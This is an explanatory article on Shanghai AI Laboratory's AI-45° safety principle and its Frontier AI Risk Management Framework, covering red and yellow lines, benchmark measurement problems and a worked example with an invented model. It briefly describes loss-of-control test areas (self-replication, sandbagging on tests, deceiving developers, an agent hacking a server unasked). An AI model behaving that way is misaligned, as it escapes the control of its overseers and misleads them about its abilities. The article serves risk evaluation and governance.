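# Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° principle and its frontier AI risk management framework

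## What are the AI-45° principle and the Framework, and who made them?

The AI-45° principle is the proposal that the safety of AI systems should improve at the same rate as their capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, introduced it in July 2024 as the "AI-45° Law". The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which equal progress in both traces a 45-degree line. A year later, the Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework), a procedure for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers who follow it identify ways a model could cause severe harm, test the model for them, and use the results to decide whether to release it normally, release it with stronger safeguards or hold it back.

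*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the Laboratory's first published tests of models against the Framework. The tests concentrated on risks that could threaten public health, national security or the stability of a society, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or attacking computer networks by itself.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

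The Laboratory opened in 2020 with the support of Shanghai's city government. It builds AI models and studies their dangers. Its Intern family includes InternLM, a series of language models, and InternVL, which handles images and text. Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist, has been the main public advocate of the AI-45° principle. The Laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI does much of the safety research, and Chen and colleagues there produced the first published tests under the Framework. The tests covered 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the Laboratory's own Intern models.

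State backing gives the Laboratory standing, but no power to license a model or fine a company. That standing is fairly clear from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference of July 2025. The conference is China's main AI event, and Premier Li Qiang opened it in both 2024 and 2025. The Laboratory organised one of its plenary sessions with a Shanghai district government and an academic alliance. At another, Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (China's state planning agency), cited the "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. His praise doesn't bind companies, but it suggests that the idea has some support in the central government.

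*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes Concordia AI as an independent social enterprise, meaning an organisation with a public mission, in this case AI safety and governance. It advises, brings people together and publishes, but it neither regulates AI nor develops frontier models. It has written surveys of AI safety work in China and in Singapore. It also runs a monitoring platform that, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks models from 15 developers for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

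The two organisations worked together before the Framework existed. On 5 July 2024, Zhou introduced the 45-degree law in his closing remarks at a forum Concordia AI hosted at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's technical staff later contributed to the Framework and the first tests. Concordia AI has called Framework 1.0 China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. That may well be right, but Concordia AI co-wrote the Framework, so it is not an independent judge of it.

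### The basic concepts

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and hold a conversation, so it can pose several kinds of danger at once. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 were near the frontier in July 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. Because the models in this category keep changing, anyone who sets rules for it has to keep testing. The Laboratory's tests also covered some models that were not at the frontier. Chen and colleagues included small ones, down to 7 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), to see whether risk grows with size.

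The Laboratory sorts risks by where the danger comes from. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four classes, including misuse, accidents and systemic risks. Misuse means that an outsider deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as a criminal who has it find a weakness in a company's software and write the code that exploits it. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an operator makes a mistake or the model misjudges a situation, perhaps in the control room of a power grid. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads through a society faster than its laws and institutions can adjust.

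The remaining class, *loss of control*, covers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI45Lab's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. It includes a passive form, in which human oversight gradually erodes, and an active form, in which the system itself works against the people in charge. Suppose an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) copies its parameters and software onto other machines without human supervision. This counts as loss of control if its operators cannot find the copies and shut them down, but not otherwise.

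A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do under set conditions. In a typical example, the Laboratory's capture-the-flag test, Chen and colleagues had a model try to gain access to a server and find a particular piece of text, the "flag", in a file there. A good score shows that the model has some of the skills needed for a cyberattack, but not that anyone will use it for one or that it would attack anything unprompted. Not all of the Laboratory's tests are capability evaluations in the strict sense. Some measure inclination, such as whether a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do. The tests on dangerous biology and chemistry measure both a model's knowledge and how often it refuses to share it.

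Developers need some rule for acting on such results, and a *frontier safety policy* is a company's published version of one. It links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. For example, a company might commit to putting specific protections in place before releasing a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, traces the form to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The Framework has a similar purpose, but the Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it for developers in general rather than for their own use, as Anthropic did with its policy, so its publication alone commits no company.

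An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek-R1. People often call such models open source, as Chen and colleagues do, but Tse and colleagues prefer the narrower term because most developers keep the training data and process private. Of the 18 models in the first tests, 13 were open-weight. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have made or see what they do with them. Many of the Framework's safeguards depend on the developer being able to monitor users, restrict them or withdraw the model, so open-weight models needed a separate document.

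### What appeared when

| Date | What appeared | Who made it | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AI-45° principle, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhou Bowen) | Principle |
| December 2024 | Position paper on the principle | Yang and colleagues | Principle |
| July 2025 | Framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Procedure |
| July 2025 | Risk analysis report, first edition | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with contributions from Concordia AI staff | Test report |
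| February 2026 | Risk analysis report, version 1.5 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Test report |
| July 2026 | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Procedure |
| 2026 (mid-September or later) | Open-weight companion to Framework 2.0 | Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer | Adaptation |

The Laboratory timed its July 2025 releases for the World AI Conference, which ran from 26 to 28 July. Chen and colleagues submitted the first risk analysis report on 22 July and revised it on the day the conference opened. Framework 1.0, which the Laboratory labels SafeWork-F1, came out as part of a wider programme called SafeWork. The other parts that Concordia AI lists are technical projects. SafeWork-V1 uses formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) to check code that AI agents write. SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training models to reason safely,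 and SafeWork-R1 is a reasoning model that the Laboratory trained with safety as one of the goals.

The "F1" label has caused some confusion over version numbers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), dated 15 February 2026, reports a second round of tests under the same title as the first. It is a test report, though readers could easily mistake it for a new edition of the Framework because the Laboratory's web summary (AI45Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*) calls it "an updated risk analysis framework". Its subtitle is "A Risk Analysis Technical Report", and AI45Lab's version history for the project describes it as a safety report with newer models and benchmarks. As of April 2026, that history listed no new text of the Framework after 1.0. Tse and colleagues build on version 2.0, which they date to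 July 2026, and mention no version in between. The Framework therefore seems to have gone straight from 1.0 to 2.0, although this evidence would not reveal a short-lived edition between April and July 2026.

The four kinds of document have similar names but different purposes. The principle is an aim for AI development as a whole. The Framework is a procedure that a developer can apply to a single model, with "red lines" for outcomes that its authors consider unacceptable and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A risk analysis report contains the Laboratory's results from testing particular models at a particular time. Those results can be out of date or wrong even if the procedure is sound, and careful testing does not correct a badly placed red line. In the open-weight companion, Concordia AI and Z.AI keep the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 and change the safeguards that stop working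 once a model's weights are public.

None of the four is a law, despite the name "AI-45° Law." Zhou was recommending a course of action, and neither he nor the Laboratory can make other developers take it. The Laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI presents the Framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. A company that ignores it breaks no rule and faces no penalty under it, even for releasing a model beyond a red line. Western frontier safety policies also began as voluntary documents, but a company that publishes one has at least made a promise in its own name. Lawmakers have also begun to draw on those policies, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, so some of their contents could become binding.

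## What does the AI-45° principle claim, and can it be measured?

Zhou Bowen set out the principle on 4 July 2024, in a plenary speech at the World AI Conference. 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024) covered the speech for a Shanghai newspaper the same day, in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy"). Zhou showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), guardrails and evaluation was piecemeal and came late. He compared the result to a limp and blamed a large gap in investment. He argued that safety and capability should advance broadly along a 45-degree line over the long run. Short departures from the line are acceptable under the principle, but AI should not stay below or above it for long.

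Zhou's objection to staying above the line was that it would hold back development and industrial use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the warning in *R2AI*, a later position paper from the Laboratory, but they expect catastrophic misalignment below the line (AI acting against human intentions, with disastrous results) and slower innovation above it. Since the first harm is much worse, one would expect a rule that treats too much safety as a smaller mistake than too little. Zhou did say in the speech that safety should have priority, but the graph shows errors in both directions the same way.

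Five months after the speech, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Zhou, turned the idea into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. They ask for capability and safety to progress at equal rates, with some flexibility within a range. They call AI whose capability has advanced further than its safety "crippled AI".

### The red and yellow lines

Yang and colleagues mark a red region below the diagonal, where capability exceeds safety by so much that the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. They also draw a yellow line, which a system reaches before the red region, to warn that safety is falling behind capability. They meant the yellow line to complement companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's.

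The red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the March 2024 meeting in Beijing with the Beijing Academy of AI, described it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five prohibitions:

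- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
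- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

These prohibitions don't fit the graph very well. The graph allows any amount of capability as long as safety keeps up with it, but the scientists in Beijing worded three of the five red lines as limits on what a system is *able* to do. Read literally, those three would forbid a system that can carry out a ruinous cyberattack alone, however good its safeguards are. A well-guarded system arguably isn't "able" in the relevant sense, and Yang and colleagues may have read the statement that way. Anyone applying the red lines has to choose between these readings without help from the graph.

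### The Causal Ladder

Zhou also described a technical route for raising safety, which he called the Causal Ladder of trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The name is a tribute to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who ranked causal reasoning in three steps: noticing that things occur together, working out what happens if you intervene, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The Laboratory's ladder also has three layers.

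*Approximate alignment* is the bottom layer. Developers train a model to behave as people prefer, usually by fine-tuning it on good answers or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns from people's ratings of its output. Sun and colleagues also include knowledge editing and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. They consider this layer practical but brittle, because the model has learned correlations that a new kind of attack can get around.

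In the *intervenable* layer, people can examine the system's workings and step in. Zhou described it as intervening on an AI system to find its causal mechanisms. Sun and colleagues include monitors that stop a model when its output passes a threshold. They also include mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. If engineers can find the part responsible for an unsafe behaviour, they may be able to change it before the behaviour appears. These methods all depend on reliable, timely feedback.

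A *reflectable* system would examine the effects and risks of its own behaviour while working on a task. Zhou listed value-based training, causal interpretability and counterfactual reasoning as methods for this layer. If a user asks for instructions to make a toxic gas, a model with approximate alignment refuses because its trainers marked such answers as bad. With intervention, a monitor catches the answer or an engineer has already disabled the part of the model that would produce it. A reflectable model would itself work out the possible consequences of answering. In July 2024, Zhou thought most work was still at the bottom layer, with some attempts at the middle one.

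Yang and colleagues add five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They range from taking in information correctly to working safely with people and other AI systems. Sun and colleagues later proposed five different levels that extend the ladder itself. They keep alignment and intervention and split reflection into three levels: imitating safe behaviour, adapting safety mechanisms through experience, and proving mathematically that safety guarantees hold.

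The ladder isn't suited to be the vertical axis of the graph, because its layers rank kinds of method without recording how well a method works. A carefully aligned model could easily be safer than one with a poor monitor added. Nobody has shown, either, that the step from alignment to intervention is as large as the step from intervention to reflection, or how much capability either step should permit.

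### Equal spending, equal rates or equal levels?

Statements by the Laboratory's staff support at least three readings of the principle, which can give different verdicts on the same developer.

Equal spending fits Zhou's diagnosis best. He compared safety with capability on how systematic the research was and on its talent, commercial incentives and computing power. At the forum the next day, according to Concordia AI, he called for balanced investment. Taken literally, that would mean spending half of a developer's research budget on safety, more than other advocates sought. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed 10% at the same forum. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third, and IDAIS had already called for at least that much. If the rest of the budget goes to capability, one third for safety gives a line of about 27 degrees on a graph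 of safety spending against capability spending, and 10% gives about 6 degrees.

On this reading, both axes use the same unit, whether money, staff or computing time, so a 45-degree line has a definite meaning. But spending doesn't measure how much safety it achieves. A developer could spend half its budget on safety research that finds nothing, or solve a serious problem cheaply. Much of the work also contributes to both capability and safety. RLHF, for example, makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to give harmful answers, so spending on it could be counted under either.

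Yang and colleagues ask for capabilities and safety to improve at equal rates. Wang Yingchun, who co-wrote their paper, similarly spoke at the 2024 forum of capabilities and safety measures advancing together at "approximately a 1:1 ratio", according to Concordia AI's summary.

Requiring equal levels of safety and capability is different from requiring equal rates of improvement, and Zhou relies on the first requirement when he says that AI is below the line and shouldn't stay there. Suppose a model scores 60 for capability and 30 for safety, and both scores rise by 10 a year. After three years the gap is still 30 points, so a developer of "crippled AI" could follow the equal-rates rule exactly and still be making crippled AI. The most sensible combination is probably to have safety improve faster than capability until the system reaches the line and to require equal rates after that, but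 this depends on knowing where the line is.

### Why 45 degrees depends on the units

The slope of a line on the graph is the change in safety divided by the change in capability, and the angle is 45 degrees when the slope is 1. Both changes have to be measured on some scale, but Yang and colleagues give no units for either axis.

Over one year, a made-up model's score on a capability test goes from 40 to 60 out of 100, and the share of harmful requests it handles safely goes from 70% to 80%. The table gives four reasonable ways to report these changes.

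| How one measures the gains | Capability gain | Safety gain | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in points out of 100 | 20 | 10 | 27° |
| Capability out of 100, safety out of 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 79° |
| Percentage growth of each score | 50% | 14% | 16° |
| Percentage growth, with safety as harmful requests per unsafe answer | 50% | 50% | 45° |

In the last row, the number of harmful requests per unsafe answer rises from 3.3 to 5, an increase of 50%. Depending on the calculation, the same model's safety has therefore improved more slowly than its capability, faster, or at exactly the same rate. Percentage growth is the same whether a score is out of 100 or 1,000, but it still depends on where the scale has its zero and on whether one counts successes or failures.

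Multiplying the safety scale by *a* and the capability scale by *b* changes the slope by a factor of *a*/*b*, so the right choice of *a* and *b* can make any upward slope 45 degrees. Stretching the safety scale more in some places than in others can also turn a record of uneven progress into a straight line, provided that both scores kept rising.

The only thing such a change of scale can't alter is whether the line slopes up or down. If a developer's new model is more capable but less safe than its old one, the line slopes down in any units that rank safer models above less safe ones, which shows that the developer is moving in the wrong direction. This test is much weaker than a test of equal progress, and it assumes agreement about which of two models is safer.

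The Laboratory could set scales for safety and capability by convention, as scientists often do with units, but deciding how much safety corresponds to one unit of capability means deciding how much risk is acceptable at each stage. That is the difficult question, and drawing the line at 45 degrees doesn't help to answer it. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) credits the Laboratory's work on the principle with measuring the boundaries of safety governance by scientific standards, but this gives the principle itself too much credit.

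### Can the principle do without a common scale?

Zhou said "broadly" and Wang said "approximately", so the principle may be meant only as a rough guide, which can be useful without a scale. When safety receives a small fraction of the people and computing power that capability does, nobody needs units to see that it should get more. But the case for giving it more is just as strong without the graph. The principle adds a warning against too much safety as well as too little, and the lack of a scale makes that warning easy to misuse. A company that wanted to skip an expensive test could claim to be above the line already, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

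Thresholds are a better answer because they need no exchange rate between safety and capability. Whether a system can copy itself without approval, for example, is a yes-or-no question. IDAIS made developers responsible for demonstrating that their systems won't cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Words in its statement such as "substantially" and "unduly" still need definitions, and IDAIS called for methods to make the lines usable before systems come close to them. The Framework also uses thresholds, and sets its own red and yellow lines.

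Sun and colleagues take a similar approach, which they call safe-by-coevolution. A developer starts with a system that is verifiably inside a defined safety margin and keeps it inside with each upgrade. If the system shows red-line behaviour, the developer halts it, redefines the margin and builds a new verified starting point. This process is easier to apply than a slope because each step either passes or fails, but it depends on who defines the margin and how anyone verifies it. With good thresholds or margins, a developer can decide what to do next without calculating an angle, so the 45-degree line serves only as motivation.

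The remaining option is to base the axes on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Sun and colleagues do this with data from the website aiben.ch. They plot leading models and report that GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 have significantly higher capability scores than safety scores, which they take as evidence of a structural problem. But the safety tests may be harder than the capability tests, and easier safety questions would close the gap without any change to the models. Scores from the same tests over several years would be better evidence of a widening gap, although once models have nearly mastered a capability test, their scores have little room to rise and the gap would appear to shrink.

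A deeper difficulty is that safety benchmarks may not measure anything separate from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for common safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of language models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced these to a single capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. For models tuned to follow instructions, this score captured about 71% of the variation in their benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

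For MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure alignment, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These two alignment tests therefore measured capability about as well as the capability benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

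If the vertical axis consists of benchmarks like these, a developer can raise its safety score by training a bigger model and doing no safety work, so a rising line wouldn't be evidence of safety progress. The results date from 2024 and cover models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and few people would now defend MT-Bench as a safety test. Ren and colleagues didn't find the problem in every benchmark, and they warn that it's hard to guess in advance which ones have it. They advise the makers of any new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

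A stricter measure would keep only the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. The typical developer's line would then be flat, and any rise would represent safety gains beyond those expected from a more capable model. This axis would be less misleading, though the choice of 45 degrees would still be arbitrary.

### SafeWork-R1

The Laboratory has tried to demonstrate the principle by building a model. *SafeWork-R1*, its technical report from July 2025, describes a reasoning model that works with both text and images. The Laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, and put it through four stages of further training.

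In the first stage, the model learned to reason at length from worked examples, many of them generated by stronger models. Reinforcement learning followed, first on general ability alone and then on safety, values and general ability together. The Laboratory chose this order because it had noticed that a model tends to lose its safety training if it is trained on harder tasks afterwards, and that a more capable model is better at avoiding unsafe answers in complicated situations. Ren and colleagues also found that some safety comes with capability. The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning, because models often write out dangerous material in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe. In the last stage, the model learned to search for outside information and to state how confident it was.

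Much of this training used scores from separate AI models called verifiers. One scored safety, another scored values, and a third scored knowledge and penalised lucky guesses, meaning correct answers given with low confidence.

The safety gains over the original Qwen model were large. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
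|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests that combine text and images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Telling safe from unsafe situations in images | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| SIUO | Text and images that are harmless apart but unsafe together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| FLAMES | Adversarial questions about values, in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 |

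The average score on the first four, which the Laboratory groups as safety tests, rose from 63.4 to 89.2. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.1 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 75.3. The XSTest-Safe result matters because a model can look safe by refusing everything, and SafeWork-R1 evidently doesn't. The score on one part of a test of moral judgement fell from 75.7 to 70.9. Across seven general benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science, the Laboratory reports an average improvement of 13.45%. It applied the same training to three other base models and reports that safety and capability rose together in those as well.

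This is good evidence against the common worry that making a model safer must make it less capable, but much weaker evidence that safety and capability progress equally. The Laboratory reports gains of 46.54% in safety and 13.45% in capability, and describes the model as achieving the AI-45° Law. Plotted directly, those gains give an angle of about 74 degrees. A model below the 45° line may need safety to rise faster than capability, but without agreed scales nobody can say whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B was below it. The units of the safety figure are also unclear. The 46.54% must be a relative gain of some kind, since the average in the safety table rose by 25.8 points, or about 41% of its starting value.

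It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the special features of the training. Learning long reasoning from stronger models would probably have raised this base model's general scores anyway. The Laboratory chose risk categories for its safety verifier's training data that were consistent with the evaluation benchmarks, so SafeWork-R1 may have trained on questions similar to the test questions. The verifier judged 85.7% of the Laboratory's own test cases correctly, more than any other model in the comparison, but it got about one in seven wrong and so could have rewarded wrong answers during training.

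In the report, "safety" also covers values and trustworthiness, and the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model gives harmful answers to users. None of them tests whether a model could copy itself, carry out a cyberattack alone or deceive its developers about its abilities. A model could gain 25 points on these benchmarks and still be just as close to crossing the red lines that the scientists set in Beijing.

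## How does the Framework decide whether a model may be released?

A developer who follows the Framework works through six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. The release decision comes in the evaluation stage, where the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. *Publications*, AI45Lab's list of the project's documents, gives these stages for Framework 1.0, and Tse and colleagues describe the same six in the same order for Framework 2.0.

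The example below follows an invented model, Larch, through the procedure. Larch writes software and can work as an agent, running commands on a computer for hours without help. Its developer, also invented, sells access to it over the internet and keeps the weights on its own servers. All of Larch's scores, probabilities and thresholds are made up.

### Risk identification

The developer starts by listing the ways a model could cause severe harm. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name risk taxonomies and threat modelling as the two most established methods for doing this. A taxonomy is a ready-made list of risks to check a model against. In threat modelling, the developer works out who or what could cause a particular harm, and by which steps.

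In the Framework's taxonomy, AI45Lab gives each of the four risk classes a threat source, the origin of the danger. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Larch.

| Risk class | Threat source | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | A criminal has Larch break into a hospital's network |
| Loss of control | The model's own tendency to undermine control | Larch breaks into a server, unasked, to get more computing power for a task |
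| Accident | An operator's error or the model's misjudgement | An engineer asks Larch to attack a power company's test network but enters the address of the live one |
| Systemic | A mismatch between the technology and society's institutions | Models like Larch find software flaws faster than companies can repair them |

Larch uses much the same skill in all four examples, but the examples need different safeguards. An identity check might keep the criminal out, but it would do nothing about the engineer, who is a legitimate customer, or about a model that breaks into a server on its own. A developer who considered only what Larch can do, and not where the danger comes from, could easily choose the wrong safeguard.

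The Framework covers some classes of risk more than others. Within loss of control, it concentrates more on the active form than the passive one. According to Tse and colleagues, Framework 2.0 specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Their list doesn't include accidents or systemic risks. Omitting systemic risks makes sense, because no test of Larch alone would reveal them. It's harder to justify omitting accidents, because a developer can test how often a model misjudges a situation in a simulated control room, and could set a limit on it.

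### Red lines and yellow lines

In the second stage, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines give early warning of them. According to Tse and colleagues, Framework 2.0 sets out both kinds of line for each domain in four tables.

The domains overlap with the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, which Yang and colleagues had already built into the AI-45° principle. The table below pairs each domain with the nearest Beijing prohibition and the tests the Laboratory uses to look for warning signs. The prohibitions are not in the Framework's own wording.

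| Domain | Nearest prohibition in the Beijing statement | What the Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Carrying out, alone, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capture-the-flag exercises; autonomous attacks |
| Biological and chemical threats | Substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the weapons conventions | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning; finding and fixing faults in laboratory protocols |
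| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue |
| Loss of control | Self-replication or self-improvement without human approval and help; undue gains in power; misleading designers or regulators about these abilities | Self-replication; AI research outside intended control; dishonesty under pressure; deliberately poor test performance |

The Laboratory and Concordia AI therefore added persuasion themselves. The Beijing prohibition on gaining power comes closest, but it concerns a system increasing its own influence, and a propagandist could use a model to mislead millions of people without increasing the model's influence. AI45Lab also lists fraud by groups of cooperating AI agents as a test area, which doesn't correspond to any single red-line domain. The Laboratory doesn't test every area each time. For example, Liu and colleagues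 covered five in February 2026.

Defining a red line as an outcome helps with a problem in the Beijing statement, which bases three of its prohibitions on what a system is *able* to do. If the red line is the disaster itself, a developer can argue that a model with a dangerous ability hasn't crossed it as long as its safeguards are reliable. The yellow line that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024 depended on capability alone, with only basic testing required below it and more rigorous assurance and safety protocols above it. Under the Framework, developers also consider the setting in which people use the model and the possible sources of harm.

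However, nobody can directly test for an outcome such as a model shutting down a power grid. A developer has to infer from safer tests how close the model is, and the yellow line has to lie far enough ahead of the red line to leave time to respond. The distance needed depends on the pace of development. If the next version of Larch will be much more capable and is due in four months, a warning that would have been early enough for a slower programme may come too late. Yang and colleagues thought placing the lines properly would require scientific consensus on both the risks and the boundaries.

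Before testing, Larch's developer defines a yellow line and a red line for cyber offence. Larch crosses the yellow line if it gives a moderately skilled attacker substantial help with a step that would otherwise have stopped them. It crosses the red line if it could carry out a severe attack on well-defended infrastructure with little or no expert help. Both definitions are clear enough to start with, but "substantial", "severe" and "well-defended" will be hard to judge later.

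### E-T-C analysis

Developers judge how close a model is to a line by considering the deployment environment (E), the threat source (T) and the enabling capability (C) together. Chen and colleagues used this E-T-C analysis from Framework 1.0 to choose what to test.

The *deployment environment* is the setting in which people use the model. For Tse and colleagues, it includes the users, the industry, the applicable regulations, the infrastructure that depends on the model and the available oversight. A change in the environment can greatly alter the risk even if the model stays the same. If thirty of the developer's own engineers use Larch on a network with no outside connection, its hacking skill is a modest concern. The same skill is much more dangerous in a public service that lets Larch act on the open internet.

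The *threat source* can be a malicious user, a misaligned model, a human mistake, or an unexpected interaction between a model and its surroundings. For Larch, the developer expects most of the danger to come from criminal groups that already know something about hacking. Complete beginners probably couldn't make much use of the results, and the best-equipped state agencies need the help less.

*Enabling capability* means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. Tse and colleagues single out "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone can cause the harm. If a would-be poisoner can already find the recipe for a toxin in a library but can't work out why the synthesis keeps failing, a model that recites the recipe adds little, while one that diagnoses the failure could remove the last obstacle. This is a good reason to test troubleshooting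 as well as knowledge, as the Laboratory does.

It's less clear whether a developer should judge capability with or without safeguards. Tse and colleagues define enabling capability as what a model can do "without additional safeguards", but they also say that developers can assess proprietary models (those whose weights stay private) as they intend to run them, with refusal training and monitoring. For example, Larch might help with 70% of harmful hacking requests before refusal training and 3% afterwards. Ordinary users will see the 3% rate, but a clever user can sometimes get around refusal training, so a careful developer would also report the 70% rate to show how bad things could get if the protections failed.

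Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, *societal resilience* (R), a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It includes public education about misinformation, good computer security, and screening by companies that make DNA to order, so that they don't supply the parts of a dangerous virus. In their version, a release crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Chen and colleagues list only E, T and C for Framework 1.0. Framework 2.0 probably still has only those three, because Tse and colleagues present the four-part version as their own way of setting a margin of safety for open-weight models and don't credit R to Framework 2.0.

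Resilience matters because a model that finds old flaws in hospital software does less damage if hospitals repair the software within a day. But a developer has little control over resilience and a commercial reason to be optimistic about it. Resilience also differs between countries, and a model sold over the internet reaches many of them at once. Larch might be below the threshold in a country with strong cyber defences and above it in a neighbouring country with weaker ones. The four-part version has no rule for which country counts. The safest choice would be to use the least resilient country where the model will be available, but few developers would want to do that.

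### Risk analysis

In the third stage, the developer gathers evidence on whether the model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this before development, before deployment and continuously after release. Before development, Larch's developer has no model to test, but it can use results from the previous version to forecast what more training will produce. It can then plan its safeguards before paying for that training.

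Once Larch is built, the developer runs two cyber tests on it. In the first, Larch solves 34 of 50 capture-the-flag tasks, up from 20 for the previous version. In the second, Larch tries to take over a copy of a medium-sized company's network from start to finish, with no security staff watching the network. It succeeds in 2 of 40 attempts, while the previous version never succeeded.

Two successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 5%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so Larch may be almost harmless in this respect or fairly dangerous. At the same rate over 400 attempts, the interval would shrink to between about 3% and 8%. Long agent tests are expensive, though, and a developer with a launch date may not want to wait.

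A test score also isn't a risk. To connect the two, the Framework recommends established methods from other fields, including event trees, fault trees and Bayesian methods. An event tree follows a chain of events forward and gives each branch a probability, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. A simple event tree for Larch might go as follows:

1. Criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to use Larch for an attack on a company.
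2. The developer's filters miss 10% of these attempts, so 20 get through.
3. Larch completes 5% of those attacks, which is one a year.
4. The target's defenders fail to stop half of the completed attacks.

The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The steps correspond loosely to E-T-C analysis with resilience added. The number of attempts depends on the threat source, the filters are part of the environment, the completion rate measures capability, and the defenders provide the resilience.

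Putting the ends of the confidence interval into the third step gives a range of 0.06 to 1.7 successful attacks a year, a 28-fold difference, even if the other numbers are exactly right. Most of those are guesses, so the result shouldn't be treated as a measurement. An event tree is still useful because the developer has to state its guesses, which lets colleagues challenge them one at a time and see which matter most.

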